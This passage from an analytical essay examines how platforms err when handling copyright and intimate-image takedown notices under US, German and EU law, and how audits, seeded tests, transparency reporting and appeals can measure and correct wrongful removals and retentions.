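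The court concluded that a filter that cannot adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression, and that a platform need not block material in advance if it would have to make its own legal assessment to find it unlawful. An AI system may therefore block an exact copy of a film at upload, but it should normally leave a possible parody up until the studio sends a notice with enough information to show that the upload infringes. The court did not say whether a language model that judged parody well could change this. Better accuracy alone might not be enough, because the court's reasoning depends on the kind of judgment a case requires.

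Germany turned the principle into numbers. Its 2021 statute tells platforms to presume that certain uploads are lawful when a filter finds a match. The upload must contain less than half of the other person's work and combine it with other material. It must also make only minor use of the work, or the uploader must mark the use as legally permitted. Minor use means up to:

- 15 seconds of film or of sound;
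- 160 characters of text;
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or other image, which the uploader may use in full.

To count as minor, a use must also earn the uploader no more than insignificant income. The video in *Lenz* would fall just outside these limits because the Prince song plays for about 20 seconds, so Lenz would have had to mark her use as permitted.

While the presumption holds, the upload stays online and the platform pays for the use through a collecting society, which gathers royalties for authors. The rightsholder can object, and the platform must then decide within a week. A trusted rightsholder can have the upload blocked during that week if a person has checked it and the upload seriously harms the work's commercial value. The statute resembles the milder measures discussed earlier, because the platform's payments reduce the rightsholder's loss from a wrong guess in the uploader's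 favor.

The statute also discourages wrongful removal. Users' associations can seek a court order against a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads, and a rightsholder who repeatedly makes false claims can temporarily lose access to the blocking system. The numerical limits still cause errors. A parody that needs 20 seconds of a film gets no automatic protection, but a 10-second clip of a goal or a punchline does, even if it harms sales.

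### The DSA's procedural costs

The DSA mostly leaves national law to decide what is illegal and regulates how platforms reach decisions. A platform that learns of illegal material and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. But a notice gives it that knowledge only if a diligent platform could see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Platforms therefore face much more legal pressure to act on a notice against an obvious pirate copy than on one that depends on a fine judgment about parody.

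Platforms above a minimum size must also give uploaders whose material they removed, and people whose notices they refused, a way to challenge the decision internally and before an independent dispute body. If the dispute body rules against the platform, the platform pays the body's fees. Both kinds of error can therefore lead to similar fees, which brings *x* and *y* closer together without anyone having to assign a monetary value to a parody. The effect depends on how many people complain, and uploaders who never learn of a removal can't complain. For serious failures, regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

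The four designs make the platform pay for its errors in different ways:

| Law | Cost of a wrongful retention | Cost of a wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|
| DMCA | Possible damages after a notice, much less likely since *Cox* | Almost none, if the platform handles counter-notices |
| Take It Down Act | Up to $53,088 per violation | Almost none, and no appeal to handle |
| EU copyright directive, with Germany's statute | Direct liability if the platform did too little to block | Complaints, and possible court orders in Germany |
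| DSA | Possible liability for evident illegality, complaints and fees | Statements of reasons, complaints and fees |

### Too much comes down, and too much stays up

Civil-society groups think the costs in the US column push platforms to remove material. According to the Congressional Research Service, they object that people may use the Take It Down Act to request the removal of lawful images, and that an uploader has no way to challenge a good-faith decision. Li, who wants the law to work, also expects "collateral damage" from a rule that demands fast removals. The groups' case is strongest for material that is not an intimate image, such as a news photograph or political cartoon that its subject reports under the Act. The right threshold for that material is much higher than 0.05, but the platform faces the same deadline and the same possible penalty if it misjudges what the material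 is. There is little evidence yet on how often this happens.

Victims and rightsholders complain that platforms leave too much up. In its 2020 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that section 512 had fallen out of balance, to the disadvantage of copyright owners. It thought courts had too easily excused platforms that ignored signs of infringement or kept repeat infringers as customers. It did not ask Congress to replace the system, and it doubted that the United States should copy Europe's blocking duties without further study. It also criticized the two-week counter-notice timetable, which can keep lawful speech offline for a long time yet gives owners little time to prepare a federal lawsuit.

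Reporting can itself harm victims of intimate-image abuse. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed victims about reporting images to platforms and found, in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, that the platforms' structures and practices made the harm worse. Li points out that even under the new law, victims must search for their own images, document them, report them, watch what happens and start again when a copy appears on another site.

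These two complaints are compatible because they concern different moments and different kinds of notice. Under US copyright law, a platform that knows of no particular infringement usually isn't liable for it, so it has little reason to look. Once a notice arrives, refusing it becomes the risky choice. A platform can therefore leave a pirated film up for months and then remove a parody within hours of a complaint. The X audit found the same pattern across two types of complaint. The platform took no action on reports that carried no legal risk and did not visibly scrutinize those that did.

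Raising the penalty for wrongful retention would help with the first problem and worsen the second. A legislator could instead fine platforms for both errors. If penalties made up nearly all of a platform's costs and regulators caught both errors equally often, a fine of about $2,800 for each wrongful removal, combined with the Take It Down Act's $53,088 penalty for wrongful retention, would set the platform's removal threshold at 0.05. In practice, the fine would have to be higher because regulators would catch fewer wrongful removals, since the removed material is no longer there to find. The United States probably could not impose such a fine, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to carry in its feeds.

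An easier option would be for Congress to require platforms to tell uploaders about removals under the Take It Down Act and to have a person consider their objections. The image would stay hidden during the review, so the victim would lose no protection. A platform that granted every report would have to pay for reviewing the objections that followed.

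## How to audit both kinds of error

Fines and appeal rights do little about errors that nobody finds. Most platforms learn of their mistakes through complaints, which reveal only some of them.

### Why ordinary records mislead

YouTube's records may show no error in Samantha Shokin's case, because her appeals failed and the video came back only when the claimant, Media Nov, withdrew. According to Novaknown, Media Nov explained that the video had earned no revenue and drawn no views, although it had 125,000 views. The company had ignored Shokin herself, and few uploaders have a reporter to write on their behalf.

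A platform normally records a wrongful removal only if the uploader objects and the platform agrees. If it wrongly removes 1,000 videos, 10% of the uploaders object, and it accepts 80% of the objections, it records 80 errors. If it then makes the objection form harder to find and only 5% object, it records 40 and could report that it had halved its errors, even though it made as many as before.

Wrongful retentions leave even less trace. If a claimant gives up after the platform rejects a valid notice, the refusal looks correct. If the claimant sends the notice again and succeeds, the platform counts two notices and one removal without marking the first decision as a mistake.

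A count of notices measures neither wrongful removals nor wrongful retentions, and a count of bad notices includes only those that somebody caught. Google reports that abusive requests targeted more than 6% of the videos named on YouTube's public copyright form in the second half of 2023. That figure covers only requests that reviewers rejected as probable false claims of ownership, so it omits the false claims they accepted. It would rise if people filed more abusive requests or if reviewers became better at spotting them.

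Outsiders can count the videos that disappear from a platform, including those whose removal no uploader contested, but this doesn't show which removals were wrongful. *Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement on YouTube* (2019) describes a random sample of 59 million YouTube videos. The researchers tested whether each was still available two weeks after publication, then looked for the kinds of video most likely to be removed through copyright notices, Content ID or YouTube's own rules. The stated reasons for removal are also unreliable. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024) reports on 83,676 videos in Germany and France, where YouTube attributed many removals to "unknown reasons" or to the deletion of the uploader's account. The researchers argue that many of these removals stemmed indirectly from copyright enforcement.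 Rogers, in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms*, points out that much research on moderation has relied on users' experiences and platforms' own reports because evidence is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Deciding a random sample again

A platform can measure its errors directly by having people decide a random sample of its notices again. The sample has to include refused notices, because every wrongful retention results from a refused notice.

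The margin-of-error formula used earlier for the Berkeley study can be turned around to give the number of cases an auditor needs. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

To estimate an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, an audit needs a sample of about 1,520 cases. Reviewing them at four minutes each takes about 100 hours.

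An auditor can find no errors in a small sample even when the system makes many. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Finding none therefore lets the auditor rule out an error rate much above 1%, but not one near 1%. Across the five billion links that Google received in 2025, a 1% error rate would mean 50 million errors.

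Granted and refused notices need separate samples. Imagine a platform that decides 100,000 notices in a month, and an auditor who re-reviews 1,500 of each kind:

| | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the month | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Cases re-reviewed | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Errors found | 15 (1%) | 300 (20%) |
| Estimated errors in the month | 950 | 1,000 |

If the auditor had checked only removals, they would have reported an error rate of 1% and missed more than half of the errors. A single sample of 1,500 from all notices would have included only about 75 refusals, which would have given a range of 11% to 29% for the 20% error rate among refusals. With 1,500 refusals, the range is 18% to 22%.

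The same numbers give the platform's error rate for each side. About 4,950 notices were unfounded (950 wrongly granted and 4,000 rightly refused), so an unfounded notice had a 19% chance of success. About 95,050 notices were well founded, and the platform refused 1,000 of them, or 1%. The platform could truthfully say that 99% of its removals were correct, although nearly one in five unfounded notices got lawful material taken down.

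### What the second reviewer sees

The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because a case file marked "removed, 0.93" could mislead them, just as wrong suggestions misled people in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues.

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, which can swamp a low error rate. If the system errs in 1% of cases and reviewers err in 5%, they will disagree with the system in about 5.9% of cases, and in most of those the system will be right. If *d* is the rate of disagreement and *f* the reviewers' error rate, the system's true error rate is

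(*d* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

This gives the correct 1%, but an auditor who thought reviewers erred only 4% of the time would get 2.1%. Sending each disagreement to another reviewer who hasn't seen either answer is safer. If that person also errs 5% of the time, independently of the first, about 1.15% of all cases will be confirmed as errors. If competent reviewers still disagree, the case counts as disputed.

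Auditors also need to see the material the system judged. In 26% of the requests that Urban and colleagues examined, it was gone by the time they looked. A platform can avoid this by keeping a copy of the notice and the targeted page as they were when the system decided. An archive of intimate images would itself be dangerous, so the platform should re-review those cases within days and then delete the images.

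Even a careful reviewer can't consider a license that is missing from the file. The auditor therefore needs to write to both parties in a random subset of cases and ask for any missing information. Re-review alone catches only errors of judgment, and errors caused by missing facts may be more common.

### Giving rare cases enough places

Intimate images are a tiny share of notices on most large platforms. If they make up 1,000 notices in a million, a random sample of 1,500 will contain one or two of them, and about a fifth of such samples will contain none. The auditor can fix this by drawing more heavily from the rare kinds and then weighting the results:

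| Kind of notice | Received | Sampled | Errors found | Notices each case stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, bulk senders | 990,000 | 600 | 6 | 1,650 | 9,900 |
| Copyright, individuals | 9,000 | 500 | 50 | 18 | 900 |
| Intimate images | 1,000 | 400 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |

The last column adds up to 10,900 errors, or 1.1% of all notices. Dividing the 96 errors found by the 1,500 cases sampled would give 6.4%, which is the error rate in the auditor's sample, not across the platform. The heavier sampling widens the margin of error on the bulk notices from half a point to about 0.8 points.

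It gives an estimate for intimate images that is accurate to within two or three percentage points. If each of those 100 errors left up an image and did 19 times the harm of an error on a pirated film, together they would do about a fifth as much harm as the 9,900 errors on bulk notices.

An auditor can also sample more heavily from widely viewed material, accounts close to closure or notices rated near the removal threshold. The weights correct for any of these choices as long as every notice has some chance of selection. If a platform re-examines only appealed decisions, the others have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for that.

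### Mystery shoppers

Auditors can also run seeded tests, in which they create cases whose correct outcome they already know. Researchers were using seeded tests on takedown notices more than 20 years ago.

Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (2004) describe a "mystery shopper" test in *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace*. In 2003 they posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, on one website hosted in Britain and another hosted in the United States. They then complained to both hosting companies on behalf of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British company removed the page almost immediately. The American company asked for the declarations that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury, and the researchers went no further.

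The researchers attributed the difference to the lack of a standard procedure in Europe. But the test covered only one company in each country, so it could not separate the law's effect from the company's habits. It also did not show that the American company had judged the claim. The researchers saw no sign that anyone there had looked at the page, and they thought a false declaration might have been enough to get it removed.

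Nas (2004), in *The Multatuli Project*, ran a larger version for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The group placed an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli with ten internet providers, on a page that gave the date and said the work was in the public domain. An invented lawyer for an invented society then claimed the copyright from a Hotmail address. Seven of the ten providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another sent the supposed lawyer its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth, which he had not requested. Two of the seven first made him fill in a questionnaire, on which he gave the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall.

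Ten providers are too few to estimate the removal rate precisely, because seven removals are compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 93%. The responses of the three providers that left the page up are more informative. XS4ALL had read the page and explained when the author died, UPC distrusted the Hotmail address, and Freeler sent only automatic replies. All three reached the right outcome, but UPC might also have refused a real author who wrote from Hotmail, and Freeler would presumably have ignored anyone. A provider that ignores every notice would get a perfect score on a test that sends only false ones.

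### Testing with pairs

To catch both errors, a seeded test needs valid and invalid notices, preferably in pairs that differ in one respect. Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Black Box Tinkering*, did this with video and image sites in Israel. For example, they made one clip that set their own footage to a copyrighted song and another with the footage alone. If only the first is removed, the song is the likely cause, not the new account or the footage.

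Half of the video sites removed infringing clips after a notice, but only 12.5% of the image sites did, so wrongful retention was common. Some sites also removed clips that infringed nothing. Every video site told uploaders about removals, but only 11% of the image sites did. The 12.5% and 11% figures probably come from very few sites, so they are better evidence that practice varied widely than of typical rates.

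Seeds also have to be independent of one another, and the reported copies of the same picture in the test on X probably were not.

Some researchers audit platforms with invented accounts, called sock puppets. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes this as the most popular method because it gives researchers the most control. But platforms may treat new accounts with no followers differently from established users. A seeded test therefore measures the error rate on the auditor's cases, and only a random sample of real notices can measure the rate on actual traffic.

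Outside auditors can safely test for wrongful retention by posting their own photographs from one account and reporting them from another. To test for wrongful removal, however, they must send a false notice, which in the United States can mean lying under penalty of perjury. Perel and Elkin-Koren obtained approval from a university ethics committee and told the platforms about their experiment once it was over, but that approval would not excuse perjury. A platform can avoid this problem by running the tests itself or by giving outside auditors permission. It should keep the number of false notices small, since each one that reaches a human reviewer takes time from a real claimant.

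### How Content ID finds a match

Researchers have learned more from seeded tests about YouTube's Content ID than about any other system. Content ID reduces a rightsholder's reference file to a fingerprint, a short code based on how the music sounds or the picture looks rather than on the file's exact contents. It does the same for each upload and searches for a matching code. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) describes Echoprint, an open-source tool for music, as having the same basic parts: a program that makes the codes, a collection of stored codes and a server that compares them. Similar sounds produce similar codes, so a pirate who alters a recording slightly may still be caught.

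When Content ID finds a match, it claims the video for the rightsholder, who can block it, track its audience or take its advertising revenue. Most rightsholders take the revenue. Google reports that Content ID made over 99% of its claims automatically in the second half of 2023.

The tolerance that lets matching systems catch altered copies also causes false matches in classical music. Nobody owns Beethoven's sonatas, but a record label can own a recording of one, and another pianist's performance will sound much like it. Berkowitz (2022) describes how this affected musicians who moved their concerts online during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the systems could not distinguish their own performances of public-domain works from protected recordings.

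In 2018, after Content ID flagged one of his videos, the music professor Ulrich Kaiser tested it informally by opening a new account and uploading recordings that were free to use under German law. He soon received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, and later Beethoven (TorrentFreak, *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads (Updated)*). Berkowitz (2023, *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance*) used Beethoven's music in an experiment designed to measure how often Content ID and Facebook's Rights Manager make false matches. He argues that independent artists lose income to such matches and spend time contesting them. Uploading free music can reveal wrongful claims, but an auditor must also upload protected music to find out how often a system misses it.

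### Good matching, bad enforcement

In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested for both errors by uploading several thousand videos to YouTube and checking which ones Content ID flagged. They kept the videos private so the public never saw them. This method misses the manual claims that some rightsholders make after watching a video, but those are under 0.5% of all claims.

The researchers judged the technology to be advanced, but the results were poor in both directions. They report an over-enforcement rate of 45%, for videos that Content ID flagged when it should not have, and an under-enforcement rate of 45%, for videos that it should have flagged and did not. Both errors can happen even if the matching is perfect, because the outcome depends on who has supplied a reference file:

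| Who supplied the reference file | Protected music | Music that nobody owns |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Correct claim | Cannot happen |
| Somebody with no rights in it | Claim for the wrong party | Wrongful claim |
| Nobody | Missed infringement | Correctly left alone |

The researchers blame the over-enforcement on copyright trolls, who claim music they have no right to. A successful claim can earn them money for as long as the video attracts viewers. US prosecutors indicted two men who allegedly took millions of dollars in advertising revenue by posing as representatives of rightsholders, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

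Major record labels used Content ID more effectively than independent ones, so their music was better protected. Bechtold and colleagues trace the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. They also found that Content ID does not account for differences between countries, so a claim that is right in one country can be wrong in another.

If the two 45% rates are shares of the videos that should and should not have drawn a claim, respectively, Content ID flagged 55% of the first group and 45% of the second. A flag on one of these test videos would then be very weak evidence that the claim was justified. However, the rates apply to the music the researchers selected, and a typical batch of uploads may contain many more current hits, which major labels have registered. Most claims divert revenue without taking a video down, so the 45% rate of wrongful claims is not a rate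 of wrongful removal.

*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that automatic copyright systems have moved from missing infringements to flagging too much, as platforms try to avoid lawsuits. The audit suggests that Content ID makes both errors, and that they affect different people. Uploaders dispute only a small fraction of its claims, so an auditor who relied on disputes would have found little evidence of either error.

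An AI adjudicator could fail in the same way if it read every notice correctly but accepted the claim of whoever filed first. Its auditor should therefore score each step separately, including whether the material matches, whether the claimant owns it, whether the use was licensed and whether it was fair use. A platform that knew only its overall error rate might buy a better matching model when it needed stricter ownership checks.

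### Extra checks for a language model

Unlike a matching system, a language model can be influenced by how a notice is worded. To measure this, the auditor can take 500 notices, rewrite each one without changing its facts, for instance in plain words or in a lawyer's style, and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change even without rewriting. If 4% change when the identical notice is submitted twice and 11% change after rewriting, the wording accounts for about seven percentage points. The direction of the changes also matters. If the rewrites are in a lawyer's style, and 40 of the 55 changes are from refusal to removal and 15 are the reverse, polished notices are getting material removed that plain ones would not.

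Swapping the parties can expose errors even when nobody knows who is right. Suppose two websites carry the same article and each claims sole ownership. The auditor gives the system a notice from the first site against the second and, separately, one from the second against the first. At most one of these notices can be well founded, so if the system grants both in 30 of 200 such pairs, it has made at least 30 wrongful removals. This test would be useful for the copied and backdated articles that fraudsters use against news sites. A simpler swap changes only the claimant's name, from a film studio's to a private person's, to test whether the system favors famous claimants.

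Models also change. A platform that rents its model from another company may get a new version with different habits, so it should keep a set of past notices, with the pages they targeted, and run both versions on them. People then need to judge only the cases where the two disagree, because wherever they agree they are right or wrong together. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 10,000 notices, with these results:

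| Who was wrong | Wrongful removals | Wrongful retentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| New model | 90 | 20 | 110 |

In 10,000 decisions, the new model makes 60 more wrongful removals and 40 fewer wrongful retentions. That is only 20 more errors overall, so a single accuracy score would barely change. But if all the notices concerned parodies, where a wrongful removal counts as four times as bad as a wrongful retention, the update would add as much harm as 200 wrongful retentions. The stored notices need regular additions because an old set won't include new kinds of complaint or new tricks.

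Measuring error rates by language and by size of claimant requires many more cases. An auditor needs about 550 cases in each language to tell reliably whether a system errs on 4% of notices in one and 8% in another, or 11,000 cases for twenty languages. About one language in 20 will look unusual by chance alone, so auditors should check a surprising result on a second sample before acting on it. Translating the same notices into each language requires fewer cases, because each notice serves as its own control, but translations may lack the slang and mixed languages of real complaints.

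The auditor should separate claimants that are large firms from individuals who have sent only a few notices. An average across both would mostly reflect the firms, as the Content ID audit suggests for major labels and Urban and colleagues' samples suggest for bulk senders.

### What a platform should publish

Article 15 of the DSA already requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A single rate would hide which error the system tends to make. A platform that uses an AI adjudicator should publish at least the following for each kind of complaint:

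- the number of notices and of links in them, with duplicates, incomplete notices and empty pages counted separately;
- how many decisions software made alone, how many a person made with its advice, and how many a person made unaided;
- the removal threshold, and how often notices rated at each probability turned out to be well founded;
- the estimated number of wrongful removals, as a share of removals and as a share of unfounded notices;
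- the estimated number of wrongful retentions, as a share of refusals and as a share of well-founded notices;
- the margin of error on each estimate, how the auditor chose the cases, and how many remained disputed;
- both error rates by language and by size of claimant, where the samples are large enough;
- the results of seeded tests, and the date of every change of model;
- how many uploaders the platform told about a removal, how many objected, and how many objections succeeded.

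The figures should leave out removals under the platform's own rules, or list them separately. Keller and Leerssen, in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, make the same distinction between takedowns that the law requires and those that platforms choose to make. Small platforms can't do all of this every month, but re-reviewing 300 removals and 300 refusals a year would take about 40 hours and would reveal a serious bias toward removal or refusal.

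If the platform picks the cases to audit, it can leave out embarrassing ones, or people can quietly correct them before the auditor arrives. To prevent this, the platform can give an outside auditor a list of every decision and its outcome as soon as the month ends. The auditor then picks cases at random, and the platform hands over the stored files for those cases.

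## How appeals correct errors and where they fail

An audit can measure how often a platform errs, but it does nothing for people whose cases fall outside the sample. On appeal, somebody decides the case again, which can restore a musician's wrongly removed video or take down an image that a woman reported without success. How much an appeal can repair depends on who decides, what evidence they see, how long they take and whether the material stays up in the meantime.

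### Three kinds of appeal

| | US counter-notice | YouTube's Content ID dispute | DSA complaint, then an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nobody, unless the claimant sues | The claimant | The platform, then an independent body that cannot force it to comply |
| Evidence | The uploader's sworn statement | The uploader's explanation and the claimant's own records | The complaint, plus whatever the platform shares |
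| Time | 10 to 14 business days | Up to 30 days, then up to 7 | No fixed limit for the platform, normally 90 days for the body |
| Material meanwhile | Down | Up if the claimant takes the revenue, down if it blocks the video | Wherever the platform's decision left it |

After a counter-notice, the claimant must sue or the video goes back up. Claimants usually give up if they expect to lose in court, but also if they can't afford a lawyer, so a restored video doesn't show that the removal was wrong.

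An uploader who objects to a Content ID claim on YouTube first sends a dispute to the claimant. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant can release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video, and the claim expires if the claimant does nothing for 30 days. If the claim is reinstated, the uploader can appeal, and the same claimant has seven days to answer. To reject the appeal, the claimant must send a formal copyright removal request, which takes the video down and puts a strike on the channel. The uploader can then send a counter-notice, and the claimant has to sue to keep the video down.

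YouTube lets the claimant decide because it doesn't know who has licensed what and can't judge ownership or fair use. The claimant often knows, but it has money at stake. The arrangement does least harm when the claimant has only taken the advertising revenue, because the video stays up and YouTube pays the money to whoever wins. If the claimant has blocked the video, it stays down, though the uploader can skip the 30-day step and start with the appeal, as YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* explains.

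Under the DSA, a platform may not decide complaints by purely automated means, and the outside body usually charges users nothing.

Uploaders can use these routes well only if they know which point to contest. Under the DSA, the statement of reasons must include the facts the platform relied on, the legal or contractual ground, why the material falls under it and how to object, as *Record Sufficiency* sets out. An AI adjudicator should also name the question that decided the case. An uploader told only that a video "infringes copyright" may write a long defense of fair use when a copy of the license would have settled the case.

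### A mistaken click at Scribd

In February 2026 the document-sharing site Scribd removed a file that the law professor Eric Goldman had uploaded 15 years earlier. The file was a federal court order, which nobody can copyright, from a dispute over virtual horses and rabbits in the online world Second Life. Goldman's *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns* describes the removal and what followed.

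The notice came from an agent working for a seller of teaching materials. It listed dozens of Scribd addresses and identified the copied works only by linking to an online shop with 863 items behind a paywall. Goldman sent a counter-notice. Scribd replied that it could restore the file only if the agent withdrew the notice or failed to respond within 14 business days. But under the statute, only a lawsuit stops the restoration, so the agent should not have been able to keep the file down just by replying.

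Ten days after the removal, the agent emailed Goldman to ask for an image of the file, which she couldn't see because Scribd had taken it down. He sent a copy from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. She withdrew the notice and explained that she had probably clicked the line above or below the one she meant. Scribd restored the file and told Goldman that mistakes are expected under the DMCA, which provides a way to correct them.

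The appeal worked, and removing a court order from 2011 for ten days probably did little harm. But it succeeded because the uploader could cite the relevant sections of the statute and find the missing evidence himself. Goldman thinks most people in the uploader's position would not have objected. The error was also easy to prevent, because software that opened the file before removing it would have found a court order instead of the copied lesson materials alleged in the notice.

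### 8.7 million reversals on YouTube

Uploaders who dispute a claim often win. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, rightsholders made 2,502,941,368 claims through Content ID that year, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%. Uploaders won 67.42% of the disputes, which is about 8.7 million reversals, or one for every 290 claims.

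Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from such figures. In 2021 the Kluwer Copyright Blog post *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* took YouTube's first report as evidence that "overblocking is real." A later post on the same blog, *YouTube's Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)*, found that the low level of abuse did not support concerns about overblocking, though it accepted that some removals and losses of revenue were unjustified.

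The figures don't show how many claims were wrong, because almost nothing is known about the 2.49 billion that nobody disputed. The error rate across all claims would be about 0.35% if every undisputed claim was right, and 67% if they were wrong as often as the disputed ones. The share of wronged uploaders who object is just as uncertain. If 1% of all claims were wrong, 8.7 million reversals would mean that about 35% of wronged uploaders got a correction, but if 10% were wrong, only about 3.5% did.

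Reversals are not always admissions of error. YouTube counts a dispute as won by the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond in time. In Berkowitz's study of 29 disputed claims, claimants released eight and let the other 21 expire. Some claimants who didn't respond may have known they would lose, and others may have had nobody to read the dispute.

Uploaders' losses are just as hard to interpret. If the claimant upholds its own claim, YouTube counts the dispute as resolved in the claimant's favor, according to its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. Uploaders who appealed such a decision in 2025 won 75% of the time, so a claimant's first refusal is weak evidence that the claim was valid. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the claimant had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

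How often people object also depends on what they stand to lose. Rightsholders took the revenue in over 90% of Content ID claims, which costs nothing to uploaders who earn no money from their videos. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that claimants requested through YouTube's public form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. That form also attracts far more abuse, so the higher rate may reflect worse claims as well as bigger losses.

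### What a count of reversals can prove

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that reversals can still be useful as a lower bound, since a platform made at least as many errors as it has admitted. This conclusion doesn't require assuming that people who appeal resemble people who don't, as an estimate of total errors from appeals would. All three authors work at Meta, and the paper is purely theoretical.

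Suppose a platform has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. By its own decisions, its error rate is at least 4.7%, which misses the target no matter how many people did not appeal. Some reversals may themselves be mistakes, but the paper calculates that the platform could have met its target only if more than 1 − (0.03 × 1,000,000 / 47,000), or about 36%, of the successful appeals should have been refused.

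This method can show that a platform missed its target, but not that it met it. If the platform had reversed 5,000 removals, it might have met its target, or it might have missed it and discouraged people from appealing. The reviewer who hears the appeal also normally has the same rulebook, training and tools as the first reviewer, so the appeal will miss any error that comes from the rulebook itself.

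TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025, with an accuracy rate of 99.2%. If that means 0.8% of the removals were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 222,000 pieces. More than 222,000 genuine reversals from the same batch would disprove the claim, but fewer would not confirm it. However, Agarwal and colleagues note that the DSA doesn't define accuracy or require platforms to set a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, which would make the comparison circular.

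The lower bound counts only reversals made on the original evidence. Removals that the platform reverses after seeing a license were also wrongful, but platforms should record them separately, because the way to prevent them is to ask for licenses earlier rather than to judge more carefully.

### Complaints and dispute bodies in Europe

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That figure covers every kind of moderation, and nearly all moderation enforces the platforms' own rules, so the 30% is very weak evidence about copyright or privacy notices. Platforms also fill in their reports differently. Only Pinterest reported any partly reversed decisions,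 according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026).

Far fewer people reach the nine outside dispute bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. In cases where it could carry out a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1%. The gap between the two figures comes largely from missing evidence. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% without full information, and it found for the complainant in nearly all of those.

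Appeals Centre Europe, another dispute body, shows how much such default decisions matter. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute settlements*. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions:

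| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Examined the material and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Examined the material and disagreed | 1,714 |
| Never received the material and found for the user by default | 7,378 |

Users won 59% of the cases in which the centre saw the material, and 88% when default decisions are included. Neither number is an error rate, because people choose which decisions to contest and rarely spend months on one they think was right. The centre also doesn't accept copyright disputes.

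Platforms have the most control over the evidence when they have removed something. If a post is still up, the centre can open the user's link even when the platform won't send the post. The centre made default decisions in about a third of cases about content left up and about two-thirds of cases about removed content. It received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but had examined the material in fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026. YouTube said in 2025 that it withheld material because the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

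Winning may not change anything either, because platforms only have to engage with the bodies in good faith. User Rights measures how often content ends up the way it recommended, including cases where it agreed with the platform. That rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok but in fewer than 7% at Meta, so a body that rules for users in 84% of cases may still do little for someone on Instagram.

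### How appeals move the threshold

A good appeal system makes wrongful removals less costly, so it lowers the removal threshold. If a share *a* of wronged uploaders appeal successfully, and each appeal repairs a share *s* of the loss, the average cost of a wrongful removal falls from *W* to

*W*(1 − *as*)

For a parody, *W* = 4 and *K* = 1. If a successful appeal repairs 75% of the loss, the threshold depends on how many people use it:

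| Wronged uploaders who appeal and win | Average cost of a wrongful removal | Removal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 3.85 | 0.79 |
| 34% | 2.98 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 0.62 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In Penney's survey, 34% of people said they would contest a mistaken takedown. A platform is therefore mostly wrong to cite its appeal form as a reason to remove doubtful parodies unless people use the form. Only a random audit can show how many wronged uploaders appeal.

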